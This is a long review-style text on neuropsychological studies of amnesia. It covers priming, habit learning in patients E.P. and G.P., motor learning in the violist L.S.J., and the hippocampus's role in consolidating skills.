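### From knowing how to nondeclarative memory

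Cohen and Squire described their result with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. They proposed that amnesia spares what a person learns as a rule or procedure but damages what they learn as a fact or event. A patient could know how to read reversed print without knowing that she had read any the day before. Cohen and Squire suggested that the distinction reflects a difference in the brain, which is a stronger claim than that it is useful for describing behaviour.

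Squire later recalled that researchers had for a time treated motor skills as an exception to the general memory loss. Work on mirror reading suggested that motor skills belonged to a larger group of skill-like abilities that amnesia did not impair, and it introduced the contrast between declarative and procedural memory into the study of amnesia.

Stem completion does not fit the contrast well. Everyone in the 1984 experiment could already complete a stem. Reading MOTEL on a list made them more likely to give that particular word, but no better at completing stems in general. The effect also appeared after a single exposure, whereas procedural learning is slow. Endel Tulving and two colleagues had already objected in 1982 that some findings did not seem to fit a simple two-way division.

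Squire and others responded by adopting the broader term "nondeclarative", which also covers priming. Squire links nondeclarative abilities to several parts of the brain, including the basal ganglia, the cerebellum, the amygdala and the neocortex.

The broader term, "nondeclarative memory", fits the results but explains less. Squire describes declarative memory as the kind that H.M. had lost and that depends on the medial temporal lobe. If nondeclarative memory is everything else, the claim that amnesic patients keep it is nearly circular. The claim is more informative when it includes a prediction about a particular ability, for instance that damage to the basal ganglia will impair habits but not memory for events.

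### When healthy people remember on an indirect test

After completing two or three stems with words from the earlier list, such as MOT as "motel", a healthy volunteer might well realise that the puzzle is connected to the list. Some volunteers will then try to recall the list whatever the instructions are. Moscovitch accepts the psychologist Larry Jacoby's point that no memory test is likely to be "process-pure", that is, to draw on only one kind of memory.

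Control participants can use conscious memory to raise their scores, which can make patients look impaired even when their priming is normal. This may have happened with the Gollin drawings. Conscious memory in controls is less likely to make impaired patients look normal, because patients could match controls who were helped by recollection only if their own priming were stronger than normal, and there is no good reason to expect that. The equal scores on stem completion are therefore more reliable evidence than H.M.'s lower score on the pictures.

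Experiments also suggest that healthy people do not usually treat stem completion as a recall test. Thinking about a word's meaning while studying it greatly improves later recall, but has little or no effect on how often people complete a stem with that word. If people were completing stems by remembering the list, thinking about meaning should have raised both scores. Researchers have also found that whether someone recognises a word can be statistically independent of whether the word shows priming.

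These results are averages, so some people may have consciously recalled some of the words. In 1991 Jacoby published a way to estimate the amount of conscious recall, again by changing the instructions. With word stems, the method uses two conditions. In the inclusion condition, people complete each stem with a studied word if they can remember one, and otherwise with the first word that comes to mind. In the exclusion condition, they must complete the stem with a word that was not on the list.

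Let $R$ be the probability that a person consciously recollects the studied word, and $A$ the probability that the word comes to mind automatically. In the inclusion condition, either will produce the word. In the exclusion condition, a person produces it only when it comes to mind and they fail to recollect that it was on the list. If $R$ and $A$ are independent, the proportions of stems that people complete with studied words are

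$$I = R + (1-R)A \qquad\text{and}\qquad E = (1-R)A$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $R = I - E$, and then $A = E/(1-R)$.

Suppose healthy people complete 60 per cent of stems with studied words under inclusion and 30 per cent under exclusion. Then $R$ is 0.30 and $A$ is about 0.43. A patient with the same $A$ and no recollection would give the studied word for about 43 per cent of stems in both conditions. She would produce fewer studied words than healthy people when asked to use them, and more when asked to avoid them.

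With the same invented figures, a little conscious recall would be hard to detect in an ordinary completion test. If the healthy people used deliberate recall on one stem in five, they would complete about 46 per cent of the stems with studied words, against the patient's 43. With only a handful of patients, a three-point gap could not be distinguished from chance. So when patients and controls score "the same", conscious memory may still have made a small contribution, though a large one is unlikely.

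The equations depend heavily on the assumption that $R$ and $A$ are independent. If the words that come to mind most readily are also the easiest to recollect, the estimate of $A$ is too low. The exclusion condition also requires patients to keep an awkward rule in mind while they work through the stems. If a patient loses track of the rule, she will produce more studied words, and the estimate of her recollection will be too low.

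### Indirect tests that patients fail

Amnesic patients fail some indirect tests. For each failure, researchers have to decide whether the controls did better because they used conscious memory or because the patients had lost something that does not depend on it.

Most early priming experiments used words that patients had known long before they became amnesic. Reading MOTEL might only make an existing vocabulary entry easier to reach for a while. If so, amnesic patients would have trouble with material that has no entry. Postle and Corkin (1998), in *Impaired word-stem completion priming but intact perceptual identification priming with novel words*, tested this with H.M. He did not show normal stem-completion priming for words that were new to him, but he did show normal priming for such words in perceptual identification, where a person tries to read a word that appears very briefly.

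H.M.'s success at identifying new words shows that they left some trace in him, even though he failed to complete stems with them. Plausibly, seeing a word's shape makes it easier to see again, but a stem brings a word to mind only if the word is already in the person's vocabulary. Both tests are indirect, so knowing that a test is indirect is not enough to predict whether an amnesic patient will pass it.

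In the lists that Verfaellie and colleagues used, every word was associated with a theme word that was itself missing. A list built around "sleep" might contain "bed", "rest" and "dream". Healthy people often produce the missing word later as if they had studied it. The patients showed less memory for these missing words than controls did, whether the instructions asked them to recall or simply to complete the stem. But for the words actually on the list, the instructions had determined whether the patients did well.

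The controls may have consciously worked out the theme and used it. *Implicit memory for novel conceptual associations in amnesia* addresses this kind of objection for a different task, in which people named members of a category. A word that had accompanied the target during study made controls more likely to give the target as an answer, but it did not have this effect on amnesic patients. The study concludes that conscious memory in the controls did not explain the difference. The patients were impaired in a form of memory that they were not asked to report.

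In the study's second experiment, people judged whether two words were related in meaning. They took longer to judge unrelated words they had previously seen together than unrelated words in new pairs, presumably because the earlier pairing made it harder to answer "unrelated". Amnesic patients showed this effect normally. This finding and Goshen-Gottstein's result with quick decisions about word pairs are evidence against the hypothesis that amnesia always prevents people from linking two separate items, even on tests that do not ask them to remember anything.

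Some researchers have proposed that patients' performance depends on whether a test relies on what a word looks like or on what it means. This would explain why patients do well with fragments and stems but badly with recall. It less easily explains why they show normal priming in relatedness judgments, which depend on meaning. No single division of the tests seems to explain all of these results, although the effect of instructions on stem completion with familiar words is well supported.

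### What the patients could still remember

The opposite worry is that amnesic patients use their remaining conscious memory on indirect tests. Bayley and Squire (2002), in *Medial Temporal Lobe Amnesia*, write that most patients with medial temporal damage can still learn a little about new facts and events, and that in many cases they seem to do so with what remains of their declarative (conscious) memory.

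H.M. showed signs of this when Milner and colleagues spent ten days training him on a short maze that he traced by touch. From the first day he remembered having done the test before, but he usually thought he had completed "a few" trials, even though the number had reached the hundreds by the end. They began each session by asking him what the stylus was for. Before trial 81 he said it was "to write it down", a reasonable answer because the stylus was a ballpoint pen. Before trial 91 he said it was for tracing the right route with the fewest mistakes.

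On the morning of his journey to Boston in 1966, he visited his mother, who was in hospital after a minor operation. On the journey he seemed not to remember the visit, but he kept saying that he felt uneasy and wondered whether something was wrong with one of his parents. By the next day the unease had gone, and he assumed that his mother had packed his suitcase as usual. It is hard to say whether he had a faint conscious memory of the hospital or a feeling that had outlasted the memory.

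Shimamura and Squire (1988), in *Long-Term Memory in Amnesia*, examined what amnesic patients retain when they show significant memory on cued recall and recognition. Participants learned sentences and later had to remember the last word of each. The patients took the test after an hour, but some controls waited one to two weeks so that the patients' weak memory could be compared with ordinary memory that had faded. This was fairer than comparing it with fresh memory. The design assumes that direct tests can detect real memory in these patients.

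Leftover conscious memory is still a poor explanation for the patients' normal stem completion. If they had completed the stems by remembering the list, they should have done at least as well relative to controls when the experimenters asked them to remember it. They did much worse, so their conscious memory was too weak to produce a normal score by itself.

Another possibility is that both tests draw on one memory, and that a weak trace is enough to bring "motel" to mind but not enough for the person to remember where the word came from. Researchers have developed this idea in models with a single memory system, and the different results under the two instructions do not rule it out. They do show that reading a word can leave a trace even when a patient fails to recall it.

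## E.P. and G.P.: a learned habit that fails when the task is rearranged

### Two patients with almost no conscious memory

H.M. kept enough conscious memory to learn a few facts about President Kennedy and to draw a plan of his bungalow, so it is hard to be sure how much of his other learning was unconscious. Two later patients, E.P. and G.P., had so little conscious memory that this is less of a worry.

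E.P. had been a ship's radio operator and then, for 28 years, an aerospace technician. In November 1992, when he was 70, he developed herpes simplex encephalitis, which at first looked like flu. The infection destroyed his hippocampus, his amygdala and most of the nearby cortex on both sides of the brain. He lost his memories of the several decades before the illness. The same infection had left G.P. amnesic in 1987, with damage to almost all of the medial temporal lobe on both sides.

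Bayley and Squire (2005), in *Failure to Acquire New Semantic Knowledge*, asked E.P. and G.P. about things they could have learned only after becoming amnesic. Each correctly answered 10 per cent of 20 easy factual questions, while eight healthy people of similar age and education averaged 90 per cent. On 55 questions about news events, they scored 2 and 4 per cent. Neither man could draw the floor plan of his own home, although Live Science's *Autopsy Shows Why Famous Patient Couldn't Remember* reports that E.P. had learned by habit to find his way around his house.

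### H.M.'s failure with pairs of objects

The main experiment with E.P. and G.P. used a task that psychologists had developed for monkeys. In one version, the monkeys saw 20 pairs of objects once a day, and the experimenters always put food under the same object in each pair. Monkeys with damage to both medial temporal lobes learned to pick the right objects over several days, as quickly as healthy monkeys. Some researchers called this habit learning, in which repeated reward gradually ties an object to a response without the animal having to remember any particular occasion.

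Amnesic people did badly on similar tasks. Squire and his colleagues suggested that people, unlike monkeys, try to memorise the answers, so a person with no conscious memory would learn nothing. Hood, Postle and Corkin tested this on H.M., who was then 69, in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task* (1999).

They used ten pairs of household objects, such as a sponge and a toy boat, and hid a dime under one object in each pair, so guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. H.M. went through all ten pairs six times a day for six days. In the first experiment he pointed to his choice. In the second, four months later, he had to reach out and move the object, as the monkeys had done.

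| Experiment | H.M., day 1 | H.M., day 6 | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 60.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% on the first round, 90.0% on the sixth round that day |
| Reaching | 41.7% | 61.7% | 88.1% on day 1, 100% on day 4 |

When the experimenters asked H.M. how he was choosing, he usually said that he picked the object on the opposite side each time. At other times he said that he was guessing, or that he had chosen the most useful object or the one he would most like to own. He never worked out that the dime was always under the same object. All the healthy volunteers realised this on the first day.

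H.M.'s improvement in the second experiment was statistically significant but slight. After a third experiment, which included another severely amnesic patient, Hood and colleagues concluded that people cannot learn this kind of task by habit.

However, H.M. had seen each pair only 36 times in each of these two experiments, and someone who learns very slowly can look like someone who isn't learning at all. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes a similar problem in an experiment on vocabulary. H.M. had learned none of eight rare words, such as "quotidian", when the experimenters stopped after 20 trials. Healthy people needed 7.3 trials on average, and the experimenters estimated that H.M. would have needed 335.

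### Eight pairs over many weeks

Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005), in *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness*, gave E.P. and G.P. a slightly easier version of the task and far more time. The patients had to select the correct object in each of eight pairs, working through the same pairs session after session for many weeks.

Both men gradually learned the task, yet at the start of each session neither could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. Because the experimenters could question the men, which is impossible with monkeys, they could establish that the habit came without a memory of the training.

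As with H.M.'s mirror drawing, the improvement from one session to the next matters most. People with medial temporal damage can learn which of two objects is correct in one or two trials, as healthy people do, but they then forget it, so conscious memory could help them only within a session.

As on the priming tests, healthy people's conscious memory makes it hard to compare them fairly with the patients. Squire said in a UC San Diego news release that people memorise so well that their capacity for habit learning is usually hidden. So the patients' habit learning may not have been impaired, even though they were much worse than healthy people at learning the task.

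### All the objects on the table at once

Once the patients had learned the task with pairs of objects, the experimenters laid out all 16 objects together and asked the patients to sort them into correct and incorrect ones. The objects and the right answers were the same as before, but BioEd Online's *humans learn without explicit thought* reports that the patients could not do it.

The new arrangement should make little difference to anyone who knows that the spoon is correct and the tape is not. The patients' failure suggests that they had not learned which objects were correct. They may instead have learned to reach for one object when they saw it beside its usual partner.

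Sorting is somewhat harder than choosing from pairs, even for someone who has learned about each object separately, so it is worth working out how much harder. Suppose that training makes the correct objects feel more right than the incorrect ones on average, but that this feeling varies randomly. In a pair, the patient can simply take whichever object feels more right. In sorting, he has to decide about each object by itself. Let $d$ be the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If the feelings about different objects vary independently and by the same amount, and he draws the line midway between the averages, his chances of being right are

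$$P_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{sort}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

A patient who scores 90 per cent on pairs would have a $d$ of about 1.8 and should sort about 82 per cent of the objects correctly. That is 13 out of 16, compared with 8 by guessing. The extra difficulty would lower his accuracy slightly, but Bayley and colleagues describe a collapse in performance.

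The patients may also have had trouble with sorting itself. They had to keep the request in mind while they dealt with 16 objects, and "correct" is an odd word to use with someone who does not remember that any of the objects was ever correct. But they had also been choosing the "correct" object when they saw the pairs, so the word alone is unlikely to have caused the failure. Asking them to sort the same objects by something visible, such as whether they are made of metal, would be a useful check. If they could do that, the difficulty would lie in what they had learned about the objects.

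Either test alone would have given a wrong impression of what E.P. and G.P. had learned. They did well with the pairs without knowing which objects were correct, and they failed at the sorting even though they had learned something. A high score with pairs is good evidence that a patient will do well with those pairs again, but a separate test is needed to find out whether he can use what he has learned in another arrangement. The same risk of misjudgment arises with language models whose scores change with the format of a test.

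### E.P. and the three-word sentences

The object task only required E.P. to choose an object, so his rigid learning might have been limited to that kind of habit. But Bayley and Squire had already found something similar in 2002, when they tried to teach him fact-like material. He studied invented three-word sentences, such as "venom caused fever", in 24 sessions over 12 weeks. In one test he saw the first two words and had to supply the third, and in another he chose the third from several options.

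By the end, he could supply the missing word for 9 of the 48 sentences (18.8 per cent) and choose it for 31 (64.6 per cent). Even with only two words to choose from, he would have got about 24 right by guessing, so he had clearly learned something, though very little for 12 weeks of study.

Squire, Stark and Clark (2004), in *The Medial Temporal Lobe*, explain why they do not think he had learned facts in the ordinary sense. He never mentioned the study sessions or gave any sign of believing that his answers were right, and he rated his confidence the same for right and wrong answers. When the experimenters then replaced the middle word with a synonym, so that he had to complete "venom induced", he got 1 out of 48 right.

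E.P. seems to have learned the sentence as a single string of words rather than a link between "venom" and "fever". If he had learned the link, replacing the middle word with a synonym should have made little difference, because "venom", the most useful clue, was still there.

E.P. also had a modest loss of general knowledge, perhaps including some word meanings, so he might not have recognised some of the synonyms as synonyms. This can't explain the whole result, because he did not need to understand "induced" to use "venom". An unfamiliar middle word could have distracted him, but that would still mean a small change in wording easily disrupted what he had learned.

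Healthy people can usually do much more with new verbal knowledge. In the experiment with H.M. and the rare words, the healthy participants could also use the new words correctly in sentences they had not studied.

### Why the learning might be rigid

Reber (2013), in *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory*, offers a general explanation of implicit learning, meaning learning without awareness of what one has learned. In his view, practice gradually adjusts whichever circuits a person is using, so that they do the same job better. This can happen almost anywhere in the brain, and he doubts that implicit learning has a separate brain system.

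If he is right, the habit should be rigid. Practising with pairs would improve the circuits that E.P. used to look at two objects and reach for one. Sorting 16 objects might use those circuits differently, or use others that the training had not changed. Declarative memory is more flexible, perhaps because the medial temporal lobe links the parts of an experience in a way that other brain areas can use.

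The experiments with E.P. and G.P. fit this explanation but do not test it directly. Bayley and colleagues note that researchers think habits depend on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. But Reber points out that learning by a patient with medial temporal damage shows only that the learning did not need the medial temporal lobe, not which part of the brain it relied on.

It is also unclear whether the learning was rigid because it was unconscious or because it took place without the medial temporal lobe. E.P. and G.P. lacked both awareness and a working medial temporal lobe, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage* cites earlier studies in which medial temporal damage impaired people's implicit learning of complex sequences. Some unconscious learning therefore seems to need the medial temporal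 lobe, and it might be more flexible than E.P.'s.

Reber suggests that flexible use might one day help to define the difference between declarative and nondeclarative memory, but he also warns of circular reasoning. If a memory counts as nondeclarative because it is rigid, then the rigidity of E.P.'s nondeclarative memory is not a discovery. The case for calling E.P.'s memory nondeclarative does not rest on rigidity alone, because there is separate evidence, including his brain damage and his confidence ratings.

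### Could a little conscious memory explain it?

E.P. and G.P. could still learn some facts. In another study of their knowledge, they made a few correct choices and could often add something true about the items they had chosen. They seemed to have ordinary factual knowledge, but far less of it than other people. It may have come from the small amount of medial temporal tissue that both men still had towards the back of the lobe, or from cortex outside it.

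So they might also have had a faint conscious memory of which objects were correct. Asking them about the task at the start of a session might not reveal it, because a person may forget a lesson and still recognise the right answer on seeing it. The sorting test is better evidence because the objects were in front of them. Conscious knowledge strong enough for them to master the pairs should have given them some help in sorting the same objects.

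For the sentences, the best evidence is E.P.'s confidence ratings. He was no more confident when he was right than when he was wrong, so he seems not to have known which of his answers he had learned. Squire and colleagues contrast him with less severely amnesic patients, whose confidence matches how well they do. Confidence ratings can miss very weak knowledge, but knowledge that he could not tell from a guess would hardly count as conscious memory.

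*Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* describes an explanation that doesn't require two kinds of memory, in which amnesic people have one learning system that changes too little after each experience. Such a person could not remember a lunch that happened once but could still improve at a task over hundreds of attempts. This would explain why E.P. and G.P. took so many weeks to learn, and why H.M. seemed to learn almost nothing in six days.

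A single-system account explains the sorting less well. A slow learner who has finally mastered the pairs ought to know what a fast learner knows, unless slow learning also produces a different kind of knowledge. Supporters of a single system would have to explain why it does. It is also not settled that amnesic people learn slowly. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* reports that, on its own measure, they learned quickly.

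## L.S.J. and others: what skill learning loses after hippocampal damage

The claim that amnesia "spares" skill learning can mean that patients learn something, or that they learn as well as healthy people do. H.M.'s results support only the first meaning. Researchers have since looked more closely at how patients' movements change with practice, and several have found that patients do learn, but not quite normally.

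### A violist with almost no hippocampus

L.S.J. was a professional illustrator who drew several covers for *The New Yorker*. She was also a keen amateur pilot and played the viola in orchestras and chamber groups. In 2007, when she was 57, she contracted herpes simplex encephalitis, the same infection that E.P. and G.P. had. It left her with about 4 per cent of a normal hippocampus on the left side of her brain and none on the right.

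L.S.J. has an IQ of 92. She scored 34 out of 36 when copying a complicated line figure, but 0 when asked to draw it from memory ten minutes later. She could not recall any specific episode from her life before the illness, including anything from her ten-year marriage.

L.S.J. could still play the viola from sheet music at an advanced level. Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues (2014), in *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, tested whether she could also learn new pieces. They composed three, matched for difficulty, and had her practise two of them on one day. Her playing of those two improved compared with the third, in the number of correct notes and in the opinion of other string players. The improvement was still there 14 days later, although she never realised that she was seeing the same pieces again.

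Two earlier studies had described amnesic musicians who learned new music, but those patients may have relied on surviving hippocampal tissue, and L.S.J. had hardly any. Her learning also seems to have involved more than the steadier movements that Stanley and Krakauer attribute to H.M., since a sight-reader has to work out pitch and rhythm from the page, choose fingerings and plan several notes ahead.

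However, the sheet music showed L.S.J. what to play next, so she did not have to remember it. H.M.'s daily instructions gave him similar help. The comparison with the third piece also does not show whether a healthy violist would have improved more.

### Landing a plane in a mirror

In *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning* (2022), McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues compared L.S.J. with healthy people of about her age on four motor tasks. In a pilot version, she had to move a small circle onto a larger one using the handle of a robot arm, but she kept forgetting what the circles were for. The researchers turned the small circle into a plane and the large one into a runway, and the problem disappeared immediately. If they had kept the circles, they might have mistaken her failure to remember the goal for a failure of motor learning.

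In the first task, the plane moved as a mirror image of her hand, so it went left when she reached right. She made 900 mirrored reaches over three days. The researchers measured the direction of only the first 2.5 centimetres of each 10-centimetre reach, before she had much chance to correct it by watching the plane. Someone who ignored the mirroring would miss the runways on either side by 40 degrees.

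L.S.J.'s error fell by 23 degrees between the start of the first day and the end of the third. The ten controls' error fell by 27 degrees on average, and they varied so much that her result was well within the normal range.

But her learning was less stable than theirs. She got markedly worse in the second half of the first day. She kept her progress from the first day to the second, but kept much less of it than the controls did from the second to the third. When the researchers removed the mirror reversal, the controls easily went back to reaching straight for the runway, while L.S.J. kept making mirrored movements.

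The second task rotated the plane's path by 45 degrees. L.S.J. learned to compensate as well as the controls did, but when the rotation stopped she hardly changed her movements back. The researchers then reintroduced the rotation. Healthy people usually learn a rotation faster the second time, an effect called savings, but L.S.J. showed less of it than the controls.

The evidence about savings is weak. Her score was significantly low by the z method but not by the small-sample t-test that Crawford and colleagues recommend (p = 0.06). She also had less to relearn than the controls, because she had never fully unlearned the first rotation.

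In the third task, the robot pushed her hand sideways, much as it had pushed H.M.'s. She learned to push back about as well as the controls. On a scale where 1 is perfect compensation, she reached 0.90 and they averaged 0.79. The robot then briefly pushed the other way to test how quickly people could change their response.

McDougle and colleagues analysed these results with a model in which two processes learn from the same errors, one fast and one slow. Each process follows a rule of the form

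$$x_{n+1} = A\,x_n + B\,e_n$$

where $x_n$ is how much that process compensates for the push on trial $n$, and $e_n$ is the remaining error. $A$ is the proportion of earlier learning that lasts until the next trial, and $B$ is how strongly the process responds to an error. The person's total compensation is the sum of the two processes.

L.S.J. differed significantly from the controls only in the fast process's value of $A$, which was 0.87 for her and 0.25 on average for them. With no further errors to learn from, a process with her value would keep half of its learning after five trials, whereas one with theirs would keep about a thousandth. The researchers interpret her higher retention, which seems odd in a severely amnesic person, as a sign of inflexibility, because participants with higher values were slower to adjust when the push reversed. They also advise caution, because she tended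 to move more slowly than the controls and the strength of the push depended on speed.

### Why automatic correction makes mirror errors worse

People automatically adjust their next movement to reduce the error they have just seen, and in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment they did so even when it made their aim worse. With a mirror reversal, this adjustment goes in the wrong direction, which makes L.S.J.'s progress in the mirror task, like H.M.'s with the star, harder to explain than it first appears.

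Suppose that the runway is $T$ degrees to the right of the mirror line and the hand moves $h$ degrees to the right. The plane goes $h$ degrees to the left, so it misses by $T+h$. If the person automatically shifts the next reach towards the runway by a fraction $B$ of the error, then

$$h_{n+1} = h_n + B(T+h_n), \qquad\text{so}\qquad T+h_{n+1} = (1+B)(T+h_n)$$

and the error grows. A person who starts with an error of 40 degrees and corrects a tenth of it each time would be missing by about 64 degrees after five more reaches. With a rotation, the same rule shrinks the error by a factor of $1-B$ per reach. Real people do not get worse indefinitely, but McDougle and colleagues cite experimental evidence that automatic adaptation does work against them in mirror reversal. They also cite evidence that people need a deliberate strategy to overcome the reversal, at least early in training.

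This makes it unlikely that H.M. learned to trace the star through the kind of adaptation he later showed with the robot. He should also have forgotten any deliberate strategy by the next day. Amnesic patients may work out the strategy afresh in each session, and practice may make them quicker at finding or applying it. L.S.J.'s uneven progress fits this explanation. Her behaviour after the mirror was gone fits it less well, because someone who had only been following a conscious rule should have been able to drop it when it stopped working.

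When tracing the star, H.M. could also watch his pencil and correct the line as he drew it, which L.S.J.'s task was designed to prevent. He may therefore have learned to make better corrections without learning to start in the right direction. Nobody seems to have settled which he learned.

### A helicopter with unfamiliar controls

L.S.J. failed completely at part of the fourth task. She had to move a helicopter across a five-by-five grid to a landing pad by pressing keys, with six seconds for each attempt. The start, the pad and the obstacles stayed the same, and the shortest route took six presses, so in principle she could have succeeded by learning one sequence and repeating it.

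When the keys worked as expected, with the right-hand key moving the helicopter right, she learned about as well as the controls. She then tried a version with three keys that had arbitrary effects, such as moving the helicopter diagonally down and to the left. She landed it once in 33 attempts and gave up. With six arbitrary keys, she never landed it. Her performance was poor even though she pressed about as many keys per attempt as the controls.

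McDougle and colleagues think that L.S.J.'s difficulties in all four tasks come from a problem with choosing actions flexibly. In their view, motor learning combines automatic correction with deliberate decisions about what to do, and the medial temporal lobe helps people form, recall and switch between these decisions. Automatic correction could not help with the arbitrary keys, because she had to learn from scratch what each key did.

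A further test with the rotated plane supports this. The researchers showed her where the plane had landed one second late, a delay that greatly weakens automatic adaptation but leaves deliberate strategies intact. She now learned only in short, irregular spells, which suggests that most of her earlier learning had come from automatic adaptation. They could not check her strategies directly, because in another pilot she had struggled to follow the instructions when asked to report where she was aiming before each reach.

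L.S.J.'s persistence with mirrored and rotated movements may be partly a result of frontal damage. The infection also damaged her left orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe. H.M. rarely persisted with old card-sorting rules, but K.M., whose frontal lobes were damaged, often did. Testing a patient whose damage is confined to the hippocampus would help to test this explanation.

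Her failure with the arbitrary keys could also have more than one cause. She was somewhat below average on tests of working memory, which a person needs to keep three new key meanings in mind. She also had at most 70 attempts at each version, whereas E.P. needed many weeks to learn eight pairs of objects. She might have learned to land the helicopter with several thousand attempts, but such slow learning would hardly count as normal.

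It is debatable whether remembering what three keys do counts as learning a motor skill or a set of facts. McDougle and colleagues warn that it would be circular to define motor skills as whatever amnesic patients can learn. But a task can demand so much memory for facts that failing it is weak evidence about movement. Learning to use a new tool or instrument usually involves both movement and facts, and the researchers suggest that their results may reveal more about what a skill is than about what the medial temporal lobe does.

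### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi raised a similar problem much earlier. The puzzle, which researchers have since also given to language models, has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so five discs need at least 31.

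Early reports said that H.M. had learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This mattered because it would have meant that procedural memory included problem solving as well as perceptual and motor skills. Xu and Corkin questioned these reports in 2001, and it now seems that he did not learn the puzzle.

*The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia* (Winter, Broman and colleagues, 2001) described another patient with hippocampal damage, M.S., who learned poorly over daily sessions of formal testing. He later solved the puzzle by spontaneously using an approach that the researchers classed as declarative.

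M.S.'s success is possible because the puzzle has a solution that someone can work out and state. A player can, for example, move the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction round the pegs, and make the only other legal move in between. An intelligent amnesic patient who works out this rule could succeed without having kept anything from earlier sessions. A patient who forgets the rule overnight could keep failing even if their procedural memory is normal. Success or failure is therefore good evidence about procedural memory only if the experimenter knows how the patient is solving the puzzle.

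### Finger sequences after a night's sleep

L.S.J. got worse at the mirror task between the second and third days, but she was one patient and had done well the night before. In 2019, Schapiro, Reid and colleagues studied overnight change more directly in *The hippocampus is necessary for the consolidation of a task*. Their participants typed a five-digit sequence, such as 4-1-3-2-4, with one hand as fast and accurately as they could. They alternated 30 seconds of typing with 30 seconds of rest, 12 times, and repeated the session 24 hours later. The sequence was always on display, so nobody had to remember it.

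The main results come from only four of the eight amnesic patients. Schapiro and colleagues excluded the other four, along with two of the 12 controls, because they typed too few correct sequences by the end of training. They attribute the excluded patients' low scores to slow movement, since these patients were also the slowest participants at typing 1-2-3-4 in the warm-up. Two of the excluded patients had damage to the basal ganglia.

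The four remaining patients and ten controls learned at a similar rate on the first day, and both groups finished averaging 16.3 correct sequences per trial. On the second day their scores changed as follows.

| Compared with the end of the first day | Four patients | Ten controls |
|---|---|---|
| First three trials of the second day | 13.6% worse | no change |
| Last six trials of the second day | 1.9% worse | 12.4% better |

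The patients kept most of what they had learned, just as H.M. kept his skill at tracing the star, but unlike the controls, they did not improve over the interval. The researchers would have found no deficit if they had tested only the first day, or if they had tested only whether the patients remembered anything on the second.

The finding is still fragile, because the gap between the groups was significant for the first three trials but not for the last six, and four people is a very small sample. The patients' success in matching the controls on the first day is also less impressive because the entry requirement excluded patients who typed poorly. That requirement is less likely to have produced the difference in overnight change, since the researchers selected people before the second day's test.

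Schapiro and colleagues think that the hippocampus normally helps to strengthen or stabilise a memory during sleep after practice, a process called consolidation, and that the patients lacked this benefit. The experiment could not separate the effect of sleep from that of the passage of time. However, an earlier study had tested healthy older people on the same task 12 hours after training, with no sleep in between, and their results were very similar to those of the amnesic patients.

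That comparison also counts against the explanation that the controls did better on the second day because they remembered the first and got back into the task more easily. The older people who had not slept could remember their training too, yet they did not improve. But the argument relies on a comparison between two separate experiments, and a study of amnesic patients with and without sleep would give stronger evidence.

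The benefit may not be limited to sleep. *Maintenance of Procedural Motor Memory across Brief Rest Periods Requires the Hippocampus* (Mylonas, Schapiro and colleagues, 2024) extended the claim to short breaks. Sjogard (2025) describes recordings from electrodes in the hippocampus of 17 people with epilepsy who learned a typing sequence. They gained more speed across the breaks than while typing. During the breaks they also had more ripples, which are brief bursts of electrical activity at about 70 to 150 cycles a second, and the ripple rate predicted how much speed they gained. *Hippocampal Ripples during Offline Periods Predict Human Motor Sequence Learning* reports a similar relationship.

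These recordings are consistent with the hippocampus replaying a sequence while the person rests, but the correlation does not establish that the ripples cause the improvement. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* (Thompson, Rollik and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. It reports that in mice, the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, replayed a learned procedure without needing the hippocampus, and that the content of the replay predicted later improvement. Human typing may differ from what the mice learned, but if it does not, the patients' lack of overnight improvement will need another explanation.

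### The order of movements

Brain imaging of healthy people suggests that the hippocampus might help put the movements of a sequence in order before they begin. In *The Hippocampus Preorders Movements for Skilled Action Sequences*, Yewbrey and Kornysheva (2024) trained 24 people for two days to produce four sequences of finger presses from memory, which combined two finger orders with two rhythms. On the third day, in a scanner, participants prepared a sequence when they saw the picture that stood for it. On half the trials no signal to move followed, which let the researchers measure planning separately from movement.

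Activity in the hippocampus during planning predicted the order of the fingers. A computer program trained to distinguish the two orders in one rhythm could also distinguish them in the other, so it was detecting the order itself. Activity in the basal ganglia and cerebellum also rose, especially during movement, but did not predict which sequence the person was about to produce.

Temudo, Dolfen and colleagues (2025) found in *The human medial temporal lobe represents memory items in their ordinal position* that hippocampal activity reflected the positions of items in a learned sequence, whether the items were finger presses or pictures of objects. The hippocampus may therefore keep track of order in general.

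Imaging can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. Earlier scans had also found hippocampal activity while healthy people learned to type sequences, yet the four patients learned theirs at a normal rate. The tasks also differed, because Yewbrey and Kornysheva's participants had to recall which sequence went with a picture, and an amnesic patient would probably struggle with that even after learning the finger movements.

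Studies of sequence learning in amnesic patients have given mixed results. In the usual task, people press a key to match each position that lights up on a screen, and they get faster if the positions follow a repeating pattern. Amnesic patients typically learn simple patterns. Some studies have found that they also learn patterns in which each position depends on the previous two, but in a study by Curran they learned such a pattern less well than controls. Curran's patients had memory loss from several causes, including Korsakoff's syndrome.

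*Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage* (2024) examined nine men with damage confined to the CA3 subregion of the hippocampus. They watched a repeating sequence of eight Japanese characters in which each depended on the previous two, and later judged whether shorter sequences were old or new. The men recognised the sequence about as well as 18 controls did when the characters had appeared in four different places. When they had all appeared in one place, the men did no better than chance, while the controls still recognised the sequence.

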